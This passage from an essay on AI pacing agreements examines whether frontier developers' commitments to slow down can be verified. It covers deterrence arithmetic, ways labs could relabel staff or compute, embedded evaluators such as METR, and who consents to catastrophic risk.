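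Agreeing in principle committed these companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. On 30 November OpenAI went further, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking other developers to make the same commitment. But according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, OpenAI set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

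Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". She is right that Amodei never promised to stop releasing models. But if fast releases are consistent with pacing, a rival can't use them to judge whether Anthropic is keeping to any agreement.

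Governments haven't made a bargain easier. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A private agreement could also cause legal trouble, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats this as a risk that developers can reduce.

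### Why the terms have to be observable

A promise to hold back if a rival does too works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. Suppose that a developer gains $G$ if it secretly breaks an agreement, and loses $L$ if its rivals find out and start racing again. If they detect a breach with probability $q$, cheating pays when

$$(1-q)G > qL, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

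If the gain from an undetected breach equals the loss from a detected one, rivals need at least a 50% chance of detecting a breach to deter it. If the gain is three times the loss, they need at least a 75% chance. Fudenberg and Koh's race model has similar implications.

False alarms can end an agreement too. If each of five companies had a 5% chance each month of being wrongly suspected, and one false alarm ended the agreement, the agreement would have less than a 5% chance of lasting a year.

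Commitments about headcount and compute are especially hard to check. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, promises to raise safety's share to 15%. It could reach that figure by moving 50 researchers from capability work, or by counting 50 engineers who already maintain filters for customers as safety staff. Compute is at least as easy to relabel, because the same training run can make a model both more honest and more useful. OpenAI's disputed 20% pledge shows that even a precise percentage can leave a lot open to interpretation. A rival that knows these commitments are hard to check has little reason to slow down in return, even if the company making them is honest.

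Other commitments are easier to check, but each can leave a way around it.

| Commitment | What evaluators would need to see | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A share of staff | A list of people and what they work on | Count product staff as safety staff |
| A share of compute | Records of every job on the company's chips | Relabel product work, or supply only old chips |
| A delay before training | The original plan and the actual start date | Plan an unrealistically early start, then "delay" it |
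| A wait before a model helps build the next | Logs of who used the model and for what | Call capability research safety work |
| A delayed release | The release date | Keep using the model internally |

Anthropic's recent steps have some of these weaknesses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for training, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. The blog is openly hostile and has no evidence that Anthropic misreported anything. But its objection would apply to an honest company too, and Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

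Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can therefore measure something close to the speed that a pacing agreement would limit. However, the estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. With a range that wide, a competitor would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had cut its pace by a fifth.

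In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz attributes the limits on evaluators' access partly to developers' trade secrets, and worries that companies could game the risk reports Amodei wants the law to require. Evaluators could report whether a company had kept to a fixed term, such as a 60-day wait, without revealing trade secrets to rivals. They would need the logs and permission to publish any breach. Employees wrote in a July letter that the world still lacked the tools to pace development deliberately, and this kind of checking is one of those tools.

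### Who agreed to the risk?

Even a perfectly verified agreement between developers could be unfair to everyone else. If two companies agree to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe because a lower one would cost them too much, most of the people who might be harmed will have had no say. Customers can choose whether to use a product, but an unsafe product can also harm other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside it. Hugging Face had likewise not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

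A company also has a financial reason to accept too much risk on other people's behalf. Suppose it would earn an extra \$2 billion by releasing a model a month early, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs other people \$5 trillion. The expected harm is \$5 billion. If the company could pay at most \$1 trillion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only \$1 billion, so it expects to profit from a release that leaves everyone else worse off. Making the company pay in full would correct its incentives, but the people at risk still wouldn't have agreed to it, and money can't compensate those who die.

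The main reply is that every safety decision involves some trade-off. Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". Waiting can also harm people who had no say. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could bring such cures sooner. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid cars and most new medicines, as well as AI. Askell and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard for responsible development. The risk must be one most people would consider tolerable given how bad the harm could be, and the evidence for the risk estimate must be acceptable too.

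This reply shows that someone has to make trade-offs, but not that the company profiting from them should do so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors when he called for a slowdown. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and in November he asked for laws that would let a public authority block training or deployment when a model doesn't meet safety standards. Developers could choose how to meet the standards but couldn't lower them in return for revenue or a rival's cooperation.

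Relying on public authority also has problems. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says little about how to control the regulators, and that strict rules could protect the largest developers from smaller competitors. An American law would also leave out people in other countries, who would share the danger of a catastrophe but have no representation in Congress.
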